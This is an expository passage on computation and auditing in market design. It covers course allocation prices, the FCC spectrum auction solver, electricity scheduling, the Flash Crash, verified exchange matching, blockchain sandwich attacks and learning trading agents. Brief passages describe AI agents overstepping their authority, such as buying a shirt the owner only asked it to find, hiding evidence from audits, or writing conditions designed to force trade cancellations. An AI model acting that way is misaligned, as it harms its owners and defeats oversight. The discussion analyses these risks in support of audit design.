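Even with unequal budgets, there may be no prices that work perfectly. Suppose Finance and Law have one place each. Carla has 101 tokens and wants both courses or neither. Dan has 100 tokens and wants only one course, preferably Finance. If Carla gets both places, each must cost more than 100 to keep Dan out, but then she can't afford them. If Dan gets Finance, nobody takes Law, so it should be free. Finance can cost at most 100, since Dan can afford it, so Carla could buy both places and would want to.

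Budish proved that a small error is always achievable. Let $z_j$ be the number of students above the capacity of course $j$, or minus the number of empty places if the course has a positive price. With $M$ courses and at most $k$ per student, some prices give

$$\sqrt{\sum_j z_j^2} \le \sqrt{\frac{kM}{2}}.$$

With 300 courses and eight per student, the sum of the squared errors is at most 1,200, which would allow an error of two places in every course. The bound doesn't grow with course size, so it matters less in a large school.

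The proof relies on a fixed-point theorem and doesn't show how to find the prices. Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proved that finding prices within the bound is PPAD-complete, even for an algorithm that can instantly look up any student's best affordable schedule. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (Rubinstein, 2015) showed that the problem stays PPAD-complete even if budgets may differ by some constant percentage. As with the divisible goods in Fisher markets, no fast general method exists if P ≠ PPAD.

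### From seven servers to a laptop

Course Match uses tabu search. It starts from random prices and finds each student's best affordable schedule by solving a small optimisation problem. It then tries about 50 changes to the prices. Some adjust every price according to how overfull or empty the course is, while others adjust only one or a few. The search adopts the change that gives the smallest error without repeating an earlier allocation, even if that error is larger than the current one. After five steps without improvement, it starts again from new random prices.

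For the spring 2014 semester, Wharton ran the search on seven rented servers for 48 hours. It tried 2 million of the roughly $10^{1300}$ possible sets of prices and solved 4.5 billion small optimisation problems. In 95% of the 418 searches, the best result came after the error had temporarily increased, so a method that accepted only improvements would usually have stopped too soon.

Wharton can't seat more students than a room holds, so two further stages correct the result. The table shows the errors from the server that found the best final solution. The theoretical bound on the squared error was 1,404.

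| Stage | Places over or under capacity | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Search for prices | 42 | 103 |
| Raise prices until no course is overfull | 86 | 202 |
| Give students 10% more to spend on courses with empty places | 13 | 17 |

A newer algorithm, from *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (Budish, Gao and colleagues, 2023), removes the need for these repairs. It adjusts all the prices at every step and makes small changes to the budgets. If Dan had 101 tokens and Carla 100, Finance could cost 100.5 and Law could be free. Dan would take Finance, Carla couldn't afford both courses, and the error would be zero. Choosing the best budget changes for thousands of students is NP-hard in general, but standard software does it quickly on real data.

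The new algorithm found prices with zero error for every real problem the researchers tried, although the theory doesn't guarantee that such prices exist. Even the largest problems, from business schools with several thousand students, took less than an hour on an ordinary laptop. Two of the researchers are directors of the company that sells the system.

Budish and colleagues suggest that many other market equilibria may be easier to find than worst-case theory implies. But their evidence comes from only a few professional schools, and running times varied greatly between them. In earlier experiments with simulated students, adjusting one price at a time seemed to help the search, but on real data it slows the search down. A method's speed on simulated markets may therefore be a poor guide to its speed on real ones.

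### What students and auditors can check

A student who knows the prices and her budget can check that no affordable schedule scores higher on her ratings than the one she received. An auditor with everyone's ratings can repeat this for all 1,700 students and count the places taken in each course. The auditor solves 1,700 small problems instead of 4.5 billion, so the prices and schedules work well as a certificate. In the original system, the third stage can give students more than their budgets would buy, so the auditor checks that each schedule is at least as good as the best affordable one.

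This check doesn't show that the operator chose fairly among valid solutions. Wharton's seven servers each produced a different solution, and the school picked the one whose unfilled places were worth the least. An auditor would need all seven solutions to confirm that the school followed this rule.

The check also assumes that students report their ratings truthfully. In theory, students gain almost nothing by misreporting them in a large enough market. But the formal guarantee requires a number of students that grows doubly exponentially with the number of courses, so it doesn't cover real schools. Budish and colleagues instead used a program to search for profitable misreports. It found few or none at two schools. At the third, it found a simple one that the researchers had not predicted in more than a year of work on the algorithm.

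They responded by tightening the rule on budget changes. The original rule forbids changes that leave a student envying someone who started with a lower budget. Carla doesn't envy Dan, because Finance alone is useless to her, so the rule allows the change that gives Dan more money. The new rule also counts free courses. Carla would like Dan's place in Finance together with the free place in Law, so the new rule forbids the change. The original rule let students influence the budget changes by misreporting how much they value courses that anyone can have. With the new rule, the program found far fewer ways to profit from misreporting.

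### Fitting television stations into fewer channels

In 2016 and 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought broadcasting rights from television stations and sold the freed frequencies to mobile companies. It raised $19.8 billion and paid $10.05 billion of this to 175 broadcasters. Stations that didn't sell could stay on the air, but the FCC could move them to other channels.

In the buying half of this "incentive auction", the FCC made each station falling price offers. The station could agree to sell at the current price or leave the auction and keep broadcasting. Before lowering a station's price, the FCC had to check that the station would still fit alongside all the stations that had left. If it didn't fit, the FCC stopped lowering its price and bought it out at the last price it had accepted.

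Checking whether a set of stations fits into the available channels is NP-complete because it includes graph colouring, which is NP-complete, as a special case. Each point in the graph is a station, and a line joins any two stations that would interfere on the same channel. Each colour is a channel, so the stations fit if the points can be coloured so that no line joins two of the same colour.

The FCC simplified the problem before anyone wrote a solver. Calculating the combined interference from all of a station's neighbours takes days for a single assignment of channels. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017) explain in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* that the FCC instead looked at stations in pairs, accepting an assignment if no single station would interfere with more than 0.5% of another's audience. This gave a fixed list of about 2.6 million constraints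 on almost 3,000 stations, which the FCC could calculate before the auction.

### A solver trained on simulated auctions

In *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*, Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown (2018) describe how they built the solver, SATFC. They expressed each check as a logical formula, with a true-or-false variable for every pairing of a station and a channel. A formula covering all the stations had about 73,000 variables and 2.9 million conditions.

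They then listed 191 design choices and used a program to search for combinations that worked well on problems from simulated auctions. The choices included general settings of existing solvers and shortcuts specific to this auction, such as keeping the last valid assignment and moving only the new station's neighbours. The solver could also store sets of stations known to fit, since any smaller group from such a set must fit too. The search produced eight versions of the solver with different strengths, which ran in parallel.

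The researchers tested SATFC on 10,000 checks from new simulations, leaving out easy cases where the new station fits without moving any others.

| Solver | Checks solved within a minute |
|---|---|
| Commercial optimisation software | Less than half |
| Best existing logic solver | 79.96% |
| Twenty existing solvers in parallel | 81.58% |
| SATFC | 96.03% |

The easy cases made up more than 97% of all checks for the main band of channels. Including these, SATFC solved 99.902% of the checks in simulations of the national auction. In almost all of the harder checks that it solved, the station fit. This probably helped, because proving that a station does not fit is usually harder.

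### What happened when time ran out

If the solver hadn't finished after a minute, the auction treated the station as not fitting and froze its price. Suppose a station worth $5 million to its owner has accepted $12 million when a check times out. The FCC pays the $12 million. If the solver had found room for the station at this check and every later one, the price would have kept falling, the station would have left the auction once it dropped below $5 million, and the FCC would have paid nothing. Wrongly treating a station as not fitting costs the FCC money and takes the station off the air unnecessarily, but the remaining stations still fit.

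A wrong "yes" would be much worse, because the FCC would have promised a channel that didn't exist. Correctly working software couldn't make this mistake, because it accepted a "yes" only with a complete assignment of channels, which is easy to check against the constraints.

Time-outs also didn't complicate the decision for an owner who had one station and could only sell it or stay on the air. Her best strategy was to leave the auction when the price fell below the station's value, no matter how the FCC computed prices. Owners of several stations could sometimes gain by withholding one from the auction. The real auction also let stations accept money to move to a less desirable band, and Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design* that this option removed the obvious best strategy.

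In the same study's simulations, auctions that used the best existing solver instead of SATFC paid stations 22–45% more on average. In the area around New York, where researchers could compute the best possible result, the stations that went off the air were worth an average of 4.8% more than necessary. Nobody has been able to compute the best national result, so we don't know how close the real auction came to it.

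An outsider can quickly check the final channel assignments against the published constraints, and the FCC's *SATFC* release lets anyone rerun the solver. But when the solver timed out, it didn't prove that the station couldn't fit, so an auditor who wants to know whether the FCC overpaid has to solve the hard problem that the auction left unsolved.

### Similar totals, different payments

Operators of electricity markets face a related problem every day when they decide which power stations to switch on. They try to meet demand at the lowest total cost, given start-up costs and limits on how fast output can change. For years, most US operators used an approximate method called Lagrangian relaxation. Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson (2018) report in *On MIP Formulations for the Unit Commitment Problem* that these operators have moved to mixed-integer programming since 2005. This method can also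 put an upper limit on how much a schedule's cost exceeds the lowest possible cost.

*Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (Johnson, Oren and Svoboda, 1997) warned that a near-optimal total cost isn't enough when the power stations have different owners. *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* (Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren, 2008) summarises the 1997 finding that schedules with similar total costs can give individual generators different profits. This creates problems of fairness and incentives.

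A small example shows how large the difference can be. A town needs 150 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity in one hour. Plant A supplies 100 MWh for $20 per MWh. Plant B can supply the other 50 MWh for $30 per MWh plus $1,000 to start up, or Plant C can supply them for $50.20 per MWh with no start-up cost. The price equals the cost of one more MWh from the plant that meets the last of the demand, and the operator reimburses any start-up cost that the price doesn't cover.

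| | Schedule with B | Schedule with C |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of production | $4,500 | $4,510 |
| Price per MWh | $30 | $50.20 |
| Plant A's profit | $1,000 | $3,020 |
| Amount customers pay | $5,500 | $7,530 |

The schedules differ by only 0.2% in production cost, so a solver that stops within 0.5% of the lowest cost might return either one. But under the second, customers pay 37% more and Plant A makes three times the profit, even though it does exactly the same thing in both. A certificate that the total cost is within 0.5% of the minimum would be valid for both schedules. The welfare bounds for advertising auctions likewise cover only total welfare.

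If one company owned all three plants and supplied the town at a fixed price, it would hardly care which schedule the solver chose. Oren, Svoboda and Johnson (1997), in *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*, argue more generally that central scheduling can face difficulties with many owners that don't arise with one.

The FCC would have had a similar problem if it had used a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, the standard design for getting bidders to report their true values. This design keeps the most valuable possible set of stations on the air and pays each seller $j$

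$$p_j = V_j^0 - V_j^1,$$

where $V_j^0$ is the highest total value the other stations can achieve if $j$ goes off the air, and $V_j^1$ is the highest they can achieve if $j$ stays. Suppose both totals are about $10 billion and the solver gets within 1% of each. Either could then be $100 million too low, so a station that should receive $2 million might be offered $102 million or a negative amount. Leyton-Brown and colleagues report that, with the approximations they could achieve, some prices could have been wrong by several orders of magnitude. The falling-price auction avoids this because it never calculates a payment as the difference between two huge totals.

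### What an open agent market lacks

Wharton and the FCC both limited what participants could ask for. Students could rate single courses and pairs but not groups of three, and most stations only had to decide whether to accept a price. Agents that negotiate in ordinary language can attach almost any condition to an offer. A platform could make them use a standard form, but it would then ignore some of what their owners want. The resulting problem could still be hard to compute, since finding exact A-CEEI prices within Budish's bound is PPAD-complete even for the simple preferences that schools collect.

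Each market also had one operator that saw all the bids, had time to compute, and could impose the result. Wharton didn't need to predict how students would respond to prices, because the system assigned their schedules. A platform in an open market might compute equilibrium prices on a laptop but have no way to make agents trade at them. The agents may also make thousands of deals in the time the FCC allowed for one check.

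The FCC's engineers knew in advance what kind of problem to expect. Every check used the same map of stations, and no bidder could make a check harder by adding a constraint. Still, Newman and colleagues caution that bidders who behaved differently from those in their simulations might have produced harder or easier problems. In an open agent market, sellers can introduce new goods and conditions at any time, and owners can replace the models behind their agents, so a solver tuned on past offers may fail on new ones.

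A platform could still handle unsolved problems as the FCC did, by choosing a safe default, such as cancelling a complicated trade if its software can't confirm in time that every condition holds. But agents might learn to exploit the default. A television station would have gained from a time-out that froze its price at a high level, but it had no easy way to cause one. An agent that writes its own conditions could deliberately make them hard to check when it wants a trade cancelled.

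## Electronic exchanges and smart contracts: records, replay and machine-checked rules

Matching a buyer with a seller on a stock exchange or blockchain market takes very little computation, unlike the FCC's problem. These markets also keep a record of every trade, so an auditor with complete records can replay a day's trading and check that the market followed its own rules. But the records alone don't show what would have happened if one trader had acted differently, and a market can crash without breaking any rule.

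### Twenty minutes in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% for the day fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The US regulators for shares and futures, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, wrote the official account of this "Flash Crash". It begins in the market for E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index.

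| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, begin to sell, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price then starts to recover |
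| 2:40–3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier |

The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Much of that volume came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts back and forth, rather than from the many buyers that high volume usually indicates, so the program sold faster as real demand dried up. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same company's previous sale of this size had taken more than five hours.

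The regulators needed almost five months to publish this account, partly because they had to combine records from many exchanges and firms. The exchange that runs the E-mini market soon disputed it, saying that the program made up less than 9% of trading and did more than half of its selling while prices were rising. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records that identified each trading account and found that high-frequency traders traded much the same way during the crash as on the three days before.

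In 2015 US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to make other traders think prices were about to fall. He pleaded guilty to this practice, called spoofing, in 2016. The official account of the crash hadn't mentioned him. In 2017 Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin found no support for the claim that his spoofing caused the crash, and blamed the large sale and the nervous state of the market that day.

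### Why replay doesn't settle causes

These disputes are mostly about what would have happened without the fund's program or without Sarao. Suppose agent A sells 1,000 contracts and the price falls from $50 to $49. Agent B, which follows trends, then sells 1,000 more. If an auditor deletes A's order from the log and replays the rest, B still sells, which is wrong because B sold only in response to the price fall.

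Let $h_t$ be everything B has seen by time $t$, and let $\pi$ be the rule B uses to choose its orders. The log contains B's actual order, $\pi(h_t)$. To replay the market without A, the auditor needs $\pi(h'_t)$, where $h'_t$ is what B would have seen by time $t$ if A had been absent. Even a complete log doesn't provide this order unless the auditor also has $\pi$.

If a platform stores each software agent's model version, prompt, inputs and random seeds, an auditor may be able to rerun the agents from any moment with one order changed, much as Tran and Yu did when they forced a price cut in a copy of a market. After the 2010 flash crash, nobody had the decision rules of every trader, and some of the traders were people. Better trading records could have narrowed the dispute over the crash's cause but probably wouldn't have ended it.

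### What the law makes traders record and test

The crash led the SEC to order a single database of US trading, the Consolidated Audit Trail, in 2012. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. Brokers and exchanges must report every order, change, cancellation and trade in shares and listed options by 8 am on the next trading day. The database would have made the share trades of 6 May much quicker to reconstruct. But it doesn't cover futures, so it would have missed the E-mini trades that started the crash.

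The database has since become somewhat weaker. In February 2025 the SEC let brokers stop reporting customers' names, addresses and birth years to it. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the arrangement for funding it.

The European Union regulates the trading firms more directly. Since January 2018, its RTS 6 regulation has set duties for investment firms that trade by algorithm.

| Duty | What the firm must do |
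|---|---|
| Testing | Check, away from the live market, that a new or substantially changed algorithm works as intended and won't contribute to disorderly trading |
| Stress tests | Check each year that its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months |
| Monitoring | Watch trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem |
| Kill switch | Be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately, on every trading venue |
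| Records | Know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order |

EU law counts trading as algorithmic if a computer decides details such as the price, timing or size of an order with little or no human involvement. A language-model agent that trades shares for an investment firm therefore falls under RTS 6. The firm has to test substantial changes, which could be difficult if another company supplies the model and updates it without warning. The firm can show that its agent copes with heavy traffic, but it usually can't test the agent against competitors' agents. This matters because the fund's program in 2010 did damage because of how others reacted to it.

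In the US, brokers and banks remain responsible for what their AI agents do. In *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues note that bank regulators and FINRA, which oversees brokers, increasingly expect firms to address risks such as unauthorised actions by agents. The paper recommends approval gates, logs and periodic adversarial tests.

Much of what agents do is outside these rules. RTS 6 applies to firms, not to a person at home whose agent trades cryptocurrency, and none of the rules cover shopping. Fortune (2026) describes an agent that buys a shirt when its owner had only asked it to find one. Each company involved can verify only its own part of the transaction, and the payment record has no link to the owner's request. A Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents with authority to act for a user to keep real-time records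 of what they do.

Who controls the records also matters. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes an October 2026 working paper by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden. In the paper's theoretical model, more frequent audits deter some violations but give the remaining violators more reason to hide the evidence, so rare random audits work only if that evidence survives.

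### Proving that an exchange matched orders correctly

With these records, a regulator can check whether the exchange followed its matching rules. Many exchanges open the day with a call auction, which collects orders and then matches them all at once. *Formally Verified Trades in Financial Markets* (2020) defines three properties of a matching that regulators care about and proves theorems about them in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A matching is individually rational if no buyer pays more than her limit and no seller gets less than his. It is uniform if every trade has the same price. It is fair if the exchange never passes over an order in favour of a less competitive one.

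Requiring these properties can reduce the number of trades. Suppose two buyers will pay up to $10 and $6 for one share each, and two sellers will accept at least $5 and $9. Pairing $10 with $9 and $6 with $5 gives two trades, but no single price works for both, so a uniform price allows only one.

*Formally Verified Trades in Financial Markets* also proves an upper limit on the number of trades. For any price, no matching can contain more trades than the total number of buyers and sellers willing to trade at that price. At $7, one buyer and one seller are willing, so there can be at most two trades. Every trade must include a buyer who would pay at least $7 or a seller who would accept $7 or less, because if the buyer's limit is below $7, the seller's must be too. A well-chosen price is therefore a very short certificate that an exchange couldn't have arranged more trades.

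To test a real exchange, a regulator also needs to know that there is only one correct result for each trader. *Verified Double Sided Auctions for Financial Markets* (2021) proves uniqueness results of this kind. Fairness requires the exchange to fill buy orders with the highest prices first, and earlier orders first when prices are equal. If the total number of shares traded is also fixed, this rule determines how many shares each buyer gets. The same is true of sellers. The exchange may still choose which buyer to pair with which seller, but this doesn't change how much anyone trades.

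A checker takes the orders from the log, runs them through a matching program with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and compares how much each order traded in the program's output and in the log. Suppose Ann offered 100 shares at $10 one second before Ben made the same offer, and only 100 shares were then sold at $10. If the log shows that Ben's shares were sold, the exchange has broken the rule that the earlier of two orders at the same price trades first. *Double Auctions* (2024) describes running such a program on real data from an exchange to look for violations.

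During the rest of the day, exchanges match each order as it arrives. In *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions*, Garg and Sarswat (2024) built a verified program that does this in time proportional to $n \log n$ for $n$ orders, and proved that no program can be fundamentally faster. It processes ten million randomly generated orders in a couple of minutes, while an earlier verified version needed a few days. They also found serious gaps in the specification of a standard Coq component they were using, which matters because a machine-checked proof guarantees only what its specification states.

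Unlike a regret audit or rational verification, this check needs no information about traders' costs or goals. It also does not reveal why they placed their orders. An exchange's handling of Sarao's orders could pass the check, because an exchange that ranks and cancels a spoofer's orders correctly has followed its matching rules.

### When the order of trades is for sale

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain. Anyone can read the program and replay every transaction exactly. But whoever adds the next block of transactions usually chooses which pending ones to include and in what order, and can add their own. The most they can earn this way is called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

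A common target of attacks is the automated market maker, a contract that holds a pool of two tokens and sells either for the other. In the simplest version, every trade keeps the product of the two amounts constant. *Certifying optimal MEV strategies with Lean* (Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino, 2025) gives an example with 6 units each of tokens X and Y, where X is worth $4 elsewhere and Y is worth $9. A user asks to sell 3 X. She expects 2 Y but will accept 1. An attacker who controls the order of transactions can place one trade before hers and one after, which is called a sandwich attack.

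| Step | Trade | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 6 X, 6 Y |
| 1 | Attacker sells 3 X for 2 Y | 9 X, 4 Y |
| 2 | User sells 3 X for 1 Y | 12 X, 3 Y |
| 3 | Attacker sells 1 Y for 3 X | 9 X, 4 Y |

The attacker ends up with an extra Y, worth $9. The user has paid $12 for something worth $9, but would have made $6 if her trade had gone first.

To prove a limit on what attackers can extract, the contract's designer has to rule out infinitely many sequences of trades. Bartoletti and colleagues do this by assigning each state of the system a guess at how much an attacker can still extract. If no move earns more than the amount by which the guess falls, and the guess never drops below zero, the attacker's total earnings can't exceed the initial guess. With no pending user trades, the guess for the pool above is $6. Selling 3 X earns exactly that and brings the guess to zero.

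Using this method, they proved in Lean that sandwich attacks are optimal when the attacker can exploit one pending trade. The proof covers every strategy the attacker could use within the model. The general method and two fairly simple contracts took about 7,000 lines of Lean.

### Searching for attacks across several contracts

A contract that is safe alone may become unsafe when someone adds another. Suppose a betting contract pays out if a token's price in a particular pool rises above a threshold. Both the pool and the bet work as designed, but someone who controls the order of transactions can place the bet, run all the purchases of the token, collect the winnings while the price is briefly high, and only then run the sales.

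*Clockwork Finance* (2021) presents a tool that searches for such attacks without being told what they look like. It takes the current state $s$, a set $\mathcal{B}$ of allowed blocks, and a player's accounts $A$, and computes

$$\max_{B \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{a \in A} \big(\text{balance of } a \text{ after } B - \text{balance of } a \text{ in } s\big).$$

A new contract composes well with the existing ones if adding it raises this maximum for a miner by at most a small fraction. The researchers found that contracts compose well surprisingly rarely, especially when one relies on another for prices. The developer of a safe contract can't stop someone else from deploying a contract that makes it unsafe.

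The researchers modelled four popular systems: two versions of the exchange Uniswap, its rival SushiSwap, and the lender MakerDAO. To test the exchange models, they replayed about 50 million past trades, along with deposits and withdrawals, and the final states matched the blockchain exactly. The lending model left out the auctions that follow when the lender seizes a borrower's collateral, so it matched only up to the seizure.

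They then took random blocks from each month and looked for the most profitable order of the users' existing trades. For 2021, the sample contained $1.5 million of extractable value, which they extrapolated to about $56 million a month. In a separate case, a trader had made 76 ether (Ethereum's currency) from a price gap between two exchanges, and the tool found a way to make 123 ether.

The main limit is the number of possible orders. Nine transactions have 362,880 orders, ten have 3.6 million and twenty have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. The tool saves time by skipping orders that must have the same result as another, such as those that differ only in the sequence of two trades in unrelated pools, but it fully searched only blocks with up to nine relevant transactions (timing tests used a 96-core machine). For larger blocks, it tried 400,000 random orders, which is about 11% of the possibilities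 for ten transactions and 1% for eleven. Sampling worked fairly well in smaller blocks, where trying 1% of the orders found, on average, 70% of the extractable value in more than 90% of cases. Blocks with ten or more relevant transactions were rare at the time.

A random search gives only a lower limit on the possible losses. The $56 million figure is also a lower limit, because it excludes trades that an attacker could add. The tool can prove upper limits too, but only for a given state, a given list of user transactions, and the kinds of extra transactions that the analyst specifies. The proof does not cover an attacker who deploys a new contract. *Clockwork Finance* also excludes future states, because the most profitable long-run plan depends on what every other player will do.

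### An ordering rule that users can check

Another approach restricts the order of trades. Ferreira and Parkes proposed a rule that the next trade must push the price back towards its level at the start of the block whenever a remaining trade would do so. After the attacker in the example sells 3 X, the pool has more X than it started with, so the next trade must be a sale of Y if any remain in the block. The sandwich breaks this rule because the user's sale of X comes before the attacker's sale of Y. Anyone can check that a block follows the rule by going through its trades once.

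The attacker can still go first, make $6 and leave the user with 1 Y. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MEV Makes Everyone Happy under Greedy Sequencing Rule*, studied how hard it is to compute the attacker's most profitable strategy under the rule, assuming that the pool's price starts equal to the outside price. If the pool charges no fee, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the most profitable strategy, and when the attacker uses that strategy, every user does at least as well as if hers had been the only trade in the block. With any constant percentage fee, such as the 0.3% common on Uniswap, finding the most profitable strategy is NP-hard.

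Even if P ≠ NP, this hardness gives users only limited protection, because an attacker can profit without finding the best strategy, and a block with few trades may be easy to solve completely.

### Proving compliance without showing the orders

The checks so far require someone to see the orders, which traders often want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An exchange could use one in four steps:

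1. It publishes a commitment, which is a short code that fixes the full list of orders without revealing them.
2. It runs the matching program on the list and announces the trades.
3. It translates the program's steps into a long system of equations, and uses the hidden orders to produce a short proof that all the equations hold.
4. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment and the announced trades, usually in well under a second.

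Some blockchain services already use short proofs of this kind to show that they processed a batch of transactions correctly, though they often publish the transactions too. The proofs depend on cryptographic assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP. Some designs need only secure hash functions, which are also used to make the commitments, while others rely on problems that a large quantum computer could solve.

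The proof covers only the orders on the committed list. An exchange that drops Ann's order can still prove that it matched the rest correctly. To prevent this, the exchange can give each trader a receipt and let her check that her order is on the list. An exchange could also look at the orders before committing to them and add some of its own, and no proof about the matching step would reveal this.

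Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the program, which matters most for large AI models. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. Such a proof could show that an agent's output came from a particular model and prompt, but not that the output was wise or honest.

Checking an agent's actions takes less work than checking its reasoning. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system in which the agent's owner and a service provider agree on formal limits, and a gatekeeper they both trust carries out an action only if it comes with a proof that it respects those limits. The limits hold for every agent, even a malicious one. If they allow an agent to spend up to $200 on a refundable hotel room, it can't spend $201, but it can still choose a bad hotel.

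### The same pool with different traders

Irene Aldridge and others have written two recent papers on how learning agents might behave on automated market makers. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (October 2026), Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three kinds of trader on nearly two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. The "rational" trader's reward was risk-adjusted profit, the "manipulator" got a bonus for trading often, and the "herd-follower" got a bonus for following recent price trends.

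Herd-followers had the most frequent periods of heavy losses, but these were short, while manipulators had the fewest such periods, but the longest ones. The evidence is weak because it comes from one training run per set-up and a visual inspection of charts. On two of the three currencies, one version of the rational trader learned never to trade. Despite the paper's title, the experiment has no market maker. Each agent traded alone at recorded prices that its orders couldn't move, so the experiment can't show how these agents would affect a market.

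In November Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, added a mathematical model of a pool in which trades do move the price. The pool's price change in period $t$ is

$$r_t = \beta \,\mathrm{sgn}(r_{t-1}) + \eta_t,$$

where $\mathrm{sgn}(r_{t-1})$ is $+1$ after a rise and $-1$ after a fall, and $\eta_t$ is random news. If $\beta$ is positive, most traders follow the last move. If it is negative, most trade against it.

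Changing the sign of $\beta$ does not affect the size or frequency of price changes. Rises and falls are equally common, so in either case the first term is $+\beta$ half the time and $-\beta$ the other half. A regulator who monitored only volatility, trading volume or the frequency of large losses could not distinguish the two markets. But when $\beta$ is as large as the typical size of the news, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average in the herding market and 1.2 in the other.

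The regulator can tell them apart by counting how often a rise follows a rise or a fall follows a fall. Aldridge proved that about 27 price changes are enough to find the sign of $\beta$ with a 5% probability of error when $\beta$ is as large as the news. When $\beta$ is a tenth as large, 2,700 are enough, and any test needs at least about 80. In the hourly cryptocurrency data, falls clustered because of volatile periods that the model leaves out, and the test for herding was not statistically significant.

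Profit-seeking agents make the herding worse in this model, because trading against the herd always loses money and trading with it pays more as others join. In one simulation, almost none of the learning agents ended up riding the trend when 15% of them started that way, but almost all did when 40% started that way.

Professional market makers, who earn a spread for taking the other side of trades, can calm the market. But when they compete with too many trend-riders, they all leave at once. In Aldridge's example, this happens when the riders' capital reaches 1.7 times the herd's, and the market makers return only after the ratio falls below 0.7. So a platform couldn't bring them back just by restoring the conditions of the day before they left. Charging everyone a higher fee can drive out the riders, but only a payment for taking the other side gives traders a reason to do it.

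All these outcomes occur in a pool with the same pricing formula. A machine-checked proof about the formula would hold in both the calm market and the herding one, so a platform would also need to study the agents to predict which it will get.
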